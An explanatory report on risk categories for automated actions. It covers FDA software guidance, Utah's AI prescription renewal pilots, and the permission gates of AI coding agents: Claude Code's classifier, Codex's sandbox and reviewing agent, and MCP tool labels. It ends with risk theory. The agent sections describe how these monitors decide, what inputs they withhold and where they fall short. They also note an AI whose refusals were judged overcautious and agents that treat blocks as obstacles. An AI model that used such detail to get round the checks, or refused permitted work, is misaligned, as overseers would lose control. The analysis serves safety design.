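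The 2026 guidance is looser than the 2022 version in two ways. Software that offered a single recommendation used to fail the third criterion, because a doctor with only one option may simply follow it. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define that phrase. The FDA also no longer treats use in time-critical decisions as a reason to fail the third criterion.

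The FDA relaxed its policy on wellness products in the same month. It does not intend to focus on low-risk products that measure things like blood glucose or blood pressure for general wellness, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Six months earlier, it had warned the wearables company Whoop that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorized medical device. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on what the seller claims. A wristband that estimates blood pressure can be a wellness product if it is sold for tracking fitness and a medical device if it is sold for detecting hypertension. The sensor makes the same errors in both cases, and a worried owner is just as tempted to skip a pill.

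Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it added conditions Congress had not written and held back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Their argument is a good one for the simplest tools. A doctor can look up a drug interaction in a textbook that no regulator has reviewed, so it would be odd to require a review before software displays the same table.

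The argument against the exemption is that it relies on doctors to catch the software's mistakes. The fourth criterion ensures that a doctor can check the reasoning, but a busy doctor may not, much as users of AI agents approve nearly every permission prompt. This tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, called automation bias, is probably strongest when the software gives one answer and there is little time, and those are the cases where the FDA has loosened its policy. Makers of exempt software also don't have to report injuries to the FDA, which makes it harder for the FDA to learn whether the lighter treatment was a mistake.

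### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone further by letting an AI system do something the law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew existing prescriptions through Doctronic's chatbot. In October 2025, the state signed an agreement not to enforce certain licensing rules for the next 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

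The chatbot confirms the patient's identity and checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It then either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes a proposal in which Doctronic calls routine refills a "lower risk patient encounter" that deserves lighter regulation.

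The agreement excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and any change to a patient's treatment. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* also lists injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics as exclusions. Medical Economics (2026) reported that pain medications were excluded too, but the agreement's list of 192 permitted drugs includes ibuprofen, naproxen and several other painkillers. The list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart rhythm drug flecainide.

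The IMDRF framework puts software that covers several conditions in the highest category that any one of those conditions would require. Renewing a prescription is treatment, and blood thinners prevent strokes, so the whole program would fall in category III or IV. Utah bases its category on the type of action, so renewing the blood thinner apixaban falls in the same category as renewing an allergy pill.

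The tier's oversight loosens in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each one afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) repeated a report that the first phase covers 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the agreement sets the total at 250 patients. That is about 1.3 patients per drug on the list, so the AI could start renewing some drugs alone before a physician has checked any renewals of them. Even if none of the 250 cases contained a dangerous mistake, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

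In April, after learning of the program, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for its immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a new assessment, because patients can develop side effects or start taking other drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce refused a day later, replying in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal.

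Withholding or delaying a renewal can also do harm, because patients who run out of a drug, such as one for blood pressure, may stop taking it. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle blames 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States on patients not taking their medication, and attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting prescriptions. These are the company's figures, and they include obstacles such as cost that a chatbot can't remove.

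The program was still in its first phase in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% the physician wanted more information, and a second physician usually agreed with the AI. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious. The state said in an earlier update that nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

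These results are encouraging but not very strong evidence. The physicians work with Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. The physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if the chatbot failed to ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the physician might have missed that sign too. The American College of Physicians (2026) warned the board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. If it does, the cases physicians have already reviewed will no longer show how the system behaves.

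The list of drugs has also changed. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the state's AI office had removed several after safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats. Blood thinners were still on the list. Alan Smith, the head of the medical board, objected that they become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

It is unclear whether Doctronic also needs the FDA's permission. The company considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had applied. The exemption for decision support does not seem to apply once the AI acts alone, because no health professional receives its recommendation. The FDA has said it has not authorized any AI chatbots, but has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach.

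Utah's second agreement of this kind is stricter. It lets the company Legion renew psychiatric drugs, but not controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. Physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Doctronic's 91% is below both of Legion's thresholds, as is the 97% of renewals that at least one of the two physicians considered appropriate.

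## The permission rules for AI agents

An AI agent's permission system decides whether to allow each tool call just before it runs, whereas reviewers of weapons and medical devices approve a design. The system can therefore take into account what the user asked for and what the action would affect, which nobody can know when approving a design. Because these decisions are very frequent and must be quick, most systems allow the majority of actions under simple rules and examine only the rest.

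### How Claude Code decides on an action

In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves most file edits, network requests and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). In auto mode, a classifier approves them instead. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Newer versions use it by default in the terminal on every plan, and in October the company announced that most Claude apps would also make it the default.

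Each action goes through the same steps, and the first one that applies settles the matter:

1. If the user has written a rule that matches the action, Claude Code allows the action, refuses it or asks, as the rule directs.
2. Read-only actions go ahead, and so do file edits inside the project.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands that change something.

The second step relies on version control to undo bad edits, but version control only restores what someone has saved to it. Anthropic has therefore made Claude Code check for unsaved changes before it runs a command that would discard them, and pass the result to the classifier.

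A few protected files go to the classifier even though they are inside the project, including the version history and Claude Code's own settings. Damage to the history could make other mistakes permanent, and a change to the settings could loosen the rules. By default, if Claude Code recognizes a command that would erase the home folder or the whole disk, it asks the user instead of sending the command to the classifier, and refuses if nobody answers within two minutes.

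The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, set to block when in doubt, gives a yes or no, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because a persuasive excuse could lead to a bad decision, and the results of tool calls, because a web page might contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier's input doesn't always show where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", for example, it may have looked up the ID or made it up.

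### What the classifier blocks

The default block rules fall into four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Overwriting shared history, mass-deleting cloud storage, sending internal data outside |
| Weakening security | Turning off logging, changing the agent's own permissions |
| Crossing trust boundaries | Running code from an outside source, searching for login credentials, sending data to a service the user never mentioned |
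| Skipping review or affecting others | Releasing software to customers, changing shared resources that the agent did not create |

Only the first group is mainly about irreversible harm. A log that has been turned off is easy to turn back on, although nobody can recover the events missed while it was off. The last two groups are largely about authorization, so they can block harmless actions.

Most of these blocks are "soft", meaning the user can clear them with a specific request. Leaking data is a "hard" block. According to Anthropic, no request can clear it in auto mode, so a user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. A user can therefore authorize the agent to delete a database but not to send its contents to a stranger. This order of severity is reasonable because a backup may restore a deleted database, but a leak can't be undone.

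The rules also change. Anthropic's first description of auto mode listed pushing code directly to a project's main version among the blocked actions. The current default allows this unless the push breaks another rule, for example because the code contains a password. A bad push is as harmful as it was before, so Anthropic presumably dropped the old rule because it stopped too much ordinary work.

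When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the next prompted action. These limits don't account for severity, so three blocked attempts to upload a harmless log count the same as three to wipe a server. They mainly catch cases where the agent keeps trying to reach a forbidden result or the classifier lacks information about the company's systems.

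### "Clean up old branches"

One of Anthropic's examples comes from its own incident log. Suppose a team of programmers keeps its code in git, a version control program. Each branch is a separate line of work, often stored both on a programmer's computer and on a shared server. One programmer tells the agent to "clean up old branches."

The agent lists the branches on the server, which changes nothing. It then selects the branches that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. If the user has no rule about such commands, the command goes to the classifier, because it is neither a read-only action nor a file edit.

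The deletion matches the block rules on destroying data, so the classifier checks whether the programmer authorized it. The request did not mention the server, and the programmer may only have wanted to tidy up their own computer. The classifier therefore blocks the command, and the agent can ask what the programmer meant. If the programmer then names two branches to delete from the server, the deletion can go ahead.

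Anthropic calls the deletion irreversible, which is debatable, because a colleague who still has a copy of a branch can upload it again. The classifier can't directly check whether such a copy exists, but the request was too vague to authorize the deletion either way.

### Codex, Cursor and a general recipe

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on limiting what it can reach. It runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. By default, it can read files and change those in the project, but has no network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex needs approval only for actions that would cross these limits and for certain calls to outside tools. The user gives this approval unless they have delegated approvals to a reviewing agent.

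*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the division of work with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing agent examined the other 720 and denied seven. In four cases, Codex found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped to ask the user.

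The reviewing agent also rates severity. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, can approve high-risk actions only with enough authorization from the user, and denies critical-risk actions. The sandbox applies before any of these ratings and limits how much damage an action can do, without anyone having to predict the harm.

Codex would handle the request to clean up branches differently from Claude Code. It would need approval to delete a branch from the server, because that requires the network, which is off. It would also need approval to delete one from the programmer's own computer, because that changes the version history, which Codex keeps read-only. But Codex could delete an unsaved file inside the project without review, because the project is within the sandbox. Codex partly accounts for this by recommending read-only access when a folder has no version control.

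Like Claude Code, Codex limits repeated attempts. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), recent versions of Codex on Linux also block access to a file when the sandbox can't determine which rule applies.

Cursor, another coding tool, combines a sandbox and lists of permitted commands with a classifier. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier can open files before it decides. The command "python script.py" runs whatever program is in the file, so its wording doesn't show what harm it might do. Gomes and McPeak also ran the same test cases repeatedly. If the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they usually concluded that the policy was unclear and revised it.

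For agents in general, AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers much like those in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*: act alone, act and notify, or ask first. An action needs a person's approval if it is high-risk or irreversible. If the approver doesn't respond in time, the system should send the request to someone else or fall back to a safe default.

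The rule is easy to remember, but it leaves the developer with the difficult task of sorting actions. Sending a thank-you note is almost always harmless, but it is irreversible, so a literal reading of the rule requires the same approval for it as for a wire transfer. If a company follows this reading, its approvers will soon approve everything without checking it.

### Labels on tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that lets an agent use tools its developer didn't write, such as a calendar or a database. The program that supplies the tools is called a server, and the application that runs the agent is called a client. A server can attach four labels to each tool to help the client decide when to ask the user for permission.

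| Label | What it describes | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not change anything | No |
| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite something, instead of only adding to it | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, so a weather tool without labels counts as one that might destroy data, much as a new type of medical device without a predicate starts in class III. Many servers have no labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client that applied them exactly would ask the user to approve almost every action.

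The labels are only hints, because the supplier writes them and may be careless or dishonest. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July version of the specification, requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a label it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers entirely. The compromise let each client decide how much weight to give the labels.

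Labeling a destructive tool "read-only" is much more dangerous than labeling a harmless tool "destructive", because the client may skip the prompt that would have prevented the damage. The opposite mistake only gives the user an unnecessary prompt. Codex therefore always asks for approval if a tool has a "destructive" label, even if the tool also has a "read-only" one.

Even an accurate label describes a tool in isolation. A tool that searches a user's email is read-only and may be safe enough alone. It becomes more dangerous when the agent can also read untrusted web pages and send messages, because an attacker could use a web page to trick the agent into sending them private emails. The email tool's label stays the same, since the tool itself hasn't changed. A group from several companies is considering adding labels that a client can evaluate at runtime, as well as labels on what a tool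 returns.

### Spending limits

For purchases, a rule can use an amount of money instead of a label. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, lets merchants and payment companies check that an agent is allowed to buy something. The agent presents two signed "mandates", one showing that it may buy the items and another showing that it may pay for them.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present sees and approves the final purchase. A user who will be absent approves a set of constraints in advance, and the agent can later sign for a purchase that meets them. The merchant and the payment companies must check these constraints with ordinary program code rather than a language model. The screen where the user gives consent must also work without a language model.

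The protocol doesn't set any limits itself. Zinc describes an earlier version with example limits such as $500 in total, or $100 a week on groceries for a month. In the newer version, an agent may not reuse a set of constraints for another purchase unless the merchant or payment company has rejected the previous one, so a limit on the amount applies to a single purchase. The protocol also recommends that the permission expire as soon as the task allows. Further standardization is moving to working groups at FIDO, an industry alliance best known for its login standards.

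OpenAI and the payment company Stripe took a similar approach in the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which they released in 2025. The agent pays with a token that works for one merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time.

An enforced spending limit caps harm directly, which most consequence categories do not. An agent that can spend no more than $100 can't lose more than $100 in payments, however badly it misjudges a purchase. Calling a weapon nonlethal, by contrast, does not limit the injuries it causes. But a spending limit only caps the money spent, so an agent could stay within it and still harm someone by ordering the wrong medicine for $12.

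### Gates and trained dispositions

These gates are all outside the agent, but developers also train the agent itself to be careful, and the two kinds of protection are easy to confuse. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, argues that people most often lose control of an agent because they mistake advice for enforcement. An instruction in a project file such as "never delete a branch" is advice, which the agent will probably follow. A rule that makes Claude Code refuse the command blocks it even if the agent tries to run it.

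In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks the model to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when an agent works alone and a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. Anthropic also asks Claude to avoid unnecessary delays, for example by making choices that people can easily reverse. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) includes harm minimization among its five values, but its foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest evidence of that intent. A vague instruction to clean up branches therefore creates the same difficulty for a model trained on these principles as for a classifier.

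Trębacz and colleagues point out that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat a refusal as an obstacle. This is one argument for putting the permission check outside the agent, since a separate model that only approves or denies actions has no task to finish. But that model can also be wrong, and OpenAI warns that its reviewing agent does not guarantee security. A sandbox or a fixed rule is more predictable, although it can't interpret what a user meant.

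Training still matters because gates don't cover every action. Claude Code's classifier does not examine ordinary edits inside the project, and Codex's reviewing agent does not examine actions inside the sandbox. In those cases, the agent's own caution may be the only protection until a person reads the result.

An instruction given in conversation offers some protection, but less than a fixed rule. If a user tells Claude Code not to push any code, the classifier treats this as a reason to block a push. But the instruction exists only in the conversation, and Claude Code may drop it when shortening a long session. The classifier then has no record of it. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

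### Tool, command or effect

Probably the most important choice in designing these rules is whether a category describes the tool, the command as written, or its effect in a particular environment. The difference shows in a database tool that can run any instruction in SQL, a standard language for working with databases.

If the category describes the tool, a tool that runs SQL has to count as destructive, because some SQL instructions delete data. The user then gets the same prompt whether the agent looks up one customer or deletes all of them. MCP's labels describe tools in this way, and the Pentagon's nonlethal category similarly describes a weapon rather than a particular shot. A developer can apply such a category before anyone uses the tool, without knowing the circumstances.

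Rules that sort commands by type can treat looking up a customer's record differently from deleting it. Many of the rules that users write for Claude Code work this way, such as one that always allows a project's standard tests to run. Such rules are quick to apply and give the same answer every time. Utah's rule for Doctronic is similar, because it covers the act of renewing a prescription. But the same deletion command could empty a test database the agent made ten minutes ago or a live one that a hospital depends on.

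Distinguishing these two deletions requires a category based on effects. Claude Code's classifier makes several such distinctions. By default, the agent can delete the exact jobs it started earlier in the session, but not other people's jobs. The classifier also checks whether a push goes to a private or a public project. If a command deletes the folder a variable refers to, and the classifier can't determine which folder that is, it blocks the command until the agent or the user gives the exact location.

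Judging an action by its effect is difficult because the approver needs to know whether a backup exists, who else uses the data and whether the project is public, and much of this is not in the command or the user's request. Claude Code's classifier treats a project as private unless something it receives suggests otherwise. Companies can describe their systems to the classifier in plain English, including which databases are sensitive and which servers customers rely on, but its decisions then depend on somebody keeping that description up to date.

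Most systems use all three kinds of category, so it also matters which one applies first. In Claude Code, a user's rule about a specific command normally takes effect before the classifier can evaluate the circumstances. An optional setting suspends these rules in auto mode and sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, but each command must then wait for a decision.

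## What theory says about letting a category stand for harm

A rule based on effects can separate actions on a test database from actions on a hospital's, but each category still contains actions that will turn out differently, and the rule treats them all alike. The harm from treating them alike depends partly on how much losses vary within a category, and partly on how many actions there are and how often they go wrong, which the category doesn't describe.

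### Harm as a sum over categories

For each category *c*, let *N* be the number of actions, *p* the chance that an action fails, *L* the average loss from a failure and *g* the share of failures that a gate stops. The expected total harm is

$$H = \sum_c N_c \, p_c \, L_c \, (1 - g_c)$$

Two categories with very different values of *L* can still do the same total harm if people use the milder one much more often.

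In an invented example, a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a year. The company classes 8,000 of them (0.8%) as grave and sends those to an approver. About the same share of tool calls appeared irreversible in Anthropic's sample. Every action has a 1% chance of failing, and the approver stops 90% of the failures among the actions they review.

| Category | Actions | Failures | Loss per failure | Share stopped | Remaining loss |
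|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave, gated | 8,000 | 80 | $10,000 | 90% | $80,000 |
| Mild, ungated | 992,000 | 9,920 | $50 | None | $496,000 |

Mild actions end up causing about six times as much harm in total as grave ones. The gate still belongs on grave actions, because reviewing one prevents $90 of expected loss, while an equally good review of a mild action would prevent 45 cents. But the company would be wrong to think the gate has dealt with most of its losses.

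Now suppose that 992 of the ungated actions, one in a thousand, belong in the grave category. About ten of them fail, costing the company $99,200, more than it loses on all the grave actions it reviews. The placing rule is correct for 99.9% of the actions it lets through, but it misses 11% of the grave ones. Raising the approver's catch rate from 90% to 95% would save $40,000. Sending the 992 misplaced actions to the same approver would save about $89,000, so this company should probably work on its placing rule first.

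The average loss can also mislead. An average of $50 could mean that every failure costs about $50, or that one failure in 10,000 costs $500,000 and the rest cost nothing. In the second case, a company that examined its first thousand failures would have a 90% chance of finding no losses at all.

### The prevention paradox

In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) illustrated the same arithmetic with Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 or over had by far the highest risk of having an affected baby, but they had only 1% of all births and 13% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, about 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had half of the affected babies because they had 78% of all births.

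Rose concluded that many people at a small risk can produce more cases than a few at a high risk. A preventive measure may therefore do much good across a population while offering little to each person, which Rose called the prevention paradox. Few people are keen to change their diet for a tiny reduction in their own risk, even if the change would prevent thousands of heart attacks across a country.

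Rose distinguished a "high-risk" strategy, which finds the most vulnerable people and treats them, from a "population" strategy, which lowers everyone's risk a little. Requiring approval for grave actions is a high-risk strategy. Making the agent more reliable or backing up every file automatically is closer to a population strategy. In the invented example, halving the failure rate of the mild actions would save $248,000, while a perfect approver could save at most the $80,000 still being lost on the actions that need approval.

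However, a measure that applies to everyone can do more harm than good if it has even a small drawback. Rose cited a trial in which clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. Similarly, if the company checked every mild action and each check cost 50 cents in delay, it would spend $496,000 to prevent about $446,000 of losses.

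How much harm falls outside the high-risk group depends on how well the grouping predicts harm. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, applied several dementia risk scores to about 30,000 people in Norfolk, England, using up to 29 years of health records. Even with the best score, the 20% of people ranked at highest risk accounted for only 32% of later cases. About eight in ten people the scores classed as high-risk did not develop dementia.

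The company's grave category does much better, since it contains 0.8% of the actions and 62% of the losses before review, and targeting works well in such cases. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* likewise notes that, for disease, the high-risk strategy can be more efficient when many cases come from a high-risk group.

### Why irreversible actions deserve a gate

A gate can be worthwhile even for an action that is more likely to help than to hurt, if nobody can undo it. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) explain why. The typical case is deciding whether to build on wild land. An owner who waits can still build if the land turns out to be worth little as wilderness, but once they build, they can't restore land that turns out to have been precious.

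Consider an action that affects two periods. With a chance of 0.8 it earns 10 in each period, and otherwise it loses 30 in each. The owner learns which after the first period, whether or not they have acted. The expected result of acting in a single period without this information is

$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 2$$

An owner who has the information and can choose freely acts only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

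| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, with the option to stop | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Act irreversibly | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The action has the same chance of failure and the same loss per period in the first and last rows, but the owner should act at once if they can reverse it and wait if they can't. An owner who ignored the chance to learn would wrongly act now, because without new information waiting is worth only 2 and acting irreversibly is worth 4. The information adds 6 to the value of waiting. Economists call this addition quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

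The argument still allows some irreversible actions. With the payoffs above, acting at once is better than waiting if the chance of success is higher than 6/7 (about 86%). It can also be better when the possible loss is small. If the bad case meant a loss of 1 per period instead of 30, acting irreversibly would be worth 15.6 and waiting would still be worth 8. Sending a thank-you note is like this, because there is little to gain from thinking about it for another day.

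Waiting is also worthwhile only if it brings information. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not the land was developed. If the owner could learn only by acting, waiting would be worth 2, and even the irreversible action would be better. A permission prompt delays an action in much the same way. The delay has value if the approver uses it to find out which branches the user meant to delete, but not if they click "yes" after two seconds without learning anything.

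Waiting can itself be irreversible. A sailor who holds fire to identify an incoming missile may not get another chance to shoot it down. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognized, but that it can fail when people strongly dislike benefits that vary over time.

### How a "nonlethal" drug can kill

A drug classed as "nonlethal" can also kill if the dose is high enough. Some military planners have hoped to free hostages by using drugs to put everyone in a building to sleep. Pharmacologists measure the safety of such a drug by its therapeutic index (TI), the dose that kills half of people divided by the dose that incapacitates half. A drug with a TI of 1,000 can be less safe than it sounds, because a rescue team needs to incapacitate nearly everyone, including the people least sensitive to the drug, and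 that takes much more than the median dose.

Klotz, Furmanski and Wheelis (2003), in *Beware the Siren's Song*, calculated how many people such a dose would kill. In their model, the share of people affected equals the share of receptors in the body that the drug occupies. One type of receptor causes incapacitation and another causes death. A slightly more general version gives the share of people affected by a dose *A* as

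$$f(A) = \frac{1}{1 + (D_{50}/A)^n}$$

where $D_{50}$ is the median dose for the effect. The slope, *n*, describes how sharply the effect sets in as the dose rises, and the paper's model corresponds to *n* = 1. If both effects have the same slope, the dose that incapacitates 99% of people satisfies

$$\left(\frac{A}{\text{ED}_{50}}\right)^n = 99$$

where $\text{ED}_{50}$ is the median incapacitating dose. The median lethal dose is TI times as large. Substituting both into the curve for deaths gives

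$$f_{\text{death}} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{TI}^n/99} = \frac{99}{99 + \text{TI}^n}$$

With a TI of 1,000 and a slope of 1, the dose is 99 times the median incapacitating dose and kills 99/1,099, or 9%, of the people exposed, which matches the paper's result. Klotz and colleagues compare this death rate with those of ordinary weapons, citing about 35% for people shot in combat, 10% for grenades and 7% for poison gas in the First World War.

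The result is very sensitive to the slope.

| Slope | Deaths at TI 10 | Deaths at TI 20 | Deaths at TI 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 96% | 76% |
| 1 | 91% | 83% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 0.01% |

Klotz and colleagues expect real curves to be flatter than their model's, because people differ in how sensitive they are and a crowd of hostages may include children and people who are old or ill. They acknowledge that the curve is steeper if a drug does nothing until it occupies, say, 75% of the receptors. Overall, they think the model, if anything, underestimates deaths.

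That is less certain than they suggest. Known sedatives usually have a TI of 5 to 10. At those values, a slope of 1 predicts far more deaths than the roughly 17% of hostages who died in the 2002 Moscow theater siege. The real curve may have been steeper, the dose may have been lower than in the model, or treatment may have saved many people.

The slope also determines how safe a drug would have to be. Klotz and colleagues cite a US goal of incapacitating 98% of targets while killing fewer than 0.5%. Meeting that goal requires a TI of about 9,750 at a slope of 1, but only about 99 at a slope of 2. The paper's requirement of a TI of at least 10,000 therefore depends heavily on the assumed slope. Its case against existing sedatives is much stronger, because a drug with a TI of 10 would need a slope of about 4 to meet the US goal.

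These figures all assume that users deliver exactly the dose they intended. Klotz and colleagues expect users to exceed it deliberately, because too low a dose endangers their own side, while too high a dose endangers mainly the targets. Targets also keep inhaling the drug after they lose consciousness, which can raise the dose to ten or more times the intended amount. With a TI of 1,000, a tenfold overdose raises deaths from 9% to 50% at a slope of 1, and from 0.01% to 1% at a slope of 2.

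The ICRC's *Toxic Chemicals as Weapons for Law Enforcement* says there is no technical dividing line between "incapacitating" chemicals and "lethal" ones. The label "nonlethal" also covers very different substances. The tear gas CS, which irritates the eyes and airways instead of sedating people, has a therapeutic index (the ratio of lethal dose to effective dose) of more than 10,000, about a thousand times that of a typical sedative. A regulator told only that both are "nonlethal" would have little idea how many people either would kill.

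### Risk matrices and reversed rankings

One response is to classify actions by probability as well as severity, as MIL-STD-882E does for accidents. A table that combines the two ratings, called a risk matrix, contains more information than a severity category alone, but it can still rank hazards in the wrong order.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs get the same rating even though one risk is far larger, and sometimes the smaller risk gets the higher rating.

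*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example that Cox and others devised for an older version of the military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating. The first machine is a medium risk because a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, while a ten-pound spill is serious enough to make the second a high risk. But the first machine spills 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the second.

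Cox claims that a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that its decisions are worse than random ones. This can happen when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose frequency and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, with 0.5 dividing low from high, and the two scores add up to 0.75 for every hazard. The matrix rates a hazard as low risk if both scores are low, and as medium risk if one is high.

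A hazard with a frequency of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is then a medium risk, although their product is only 0.035. A hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is a low risk, with a product of 0.14. Every medium risk in this example has a smaller product than every low one, so a manager who dealt with the medium risks first would always choose wrongly and would do better choosing at random.

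The numbers are contrived, but the pattern is common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu point out that organizations work hardest to prevent the most serious hazards, which makes those hazards rare (*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, 2015).

The errors occur because hazards with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve on a graph of probability against severity, while the cells of a matrix have horizontal and vertical sides. Near any side shared by two cells with different ratings, some hazards in the higher-rated cell have a smaller expected loss than some in the lower-rated one. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) goes through the proof. If every hazard with the top rating must have a larger expected loss than every hazard with the bottom rating, cells with those ratings can't share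 a side, so a matrix needs at least three ratings.

Many autonomy rules have only two tiers and ignore probability, so they can stop an action with a small expected loss and allow one with a larger expected loss. For example, a rule that blocks actions that could lose more than $1,000 would stop an action with a 0.1% chance of losing $1,100, which is an expected loss of $1.10. It would allow an action with a 10% chance of losing $900, which is an expected loss of $90.

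Defenders of risk matrices accept much of this criticism. The risk consultant Julian Talbot agrees that matrices can mislead, especially when users are inexperienced or biased. But Talbot (2018) argues that they start useful discussions, make priorities more consistent and direct attention to the largest risks. He adds that the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating. In a reply to Cox and others, he objects that the critics examine poorly defined matrices separately from the inputs people use.

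Defining the bands with numbers makes ratings more consistent. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows bands such as a likelihood between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. Two engineers are more likely to agree on whether a hazard falls in that band than on whether it is "remote". But one hazard in the band can still be ten times as likely as another, so the errors near the edges remain. Organizations also don't always avoid the errors they could. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, most of the papers in one review of the industry's matrices did not color the cells in a logically consistent way.

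Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on Canadian data for 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (-0.81), the situation Cox warned about, but the matrix still put the real infections in the right order. It made ranking errors only after the researchers added invented hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that people should keep using matrices, but only to inform decisions.

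This is somewhat reassuring, but the test was easy because the researchers used the same severity scores for the matrix and the calculated risks. The low-risk category also contained infections whose calculated risks differed by a factor of 1,000.

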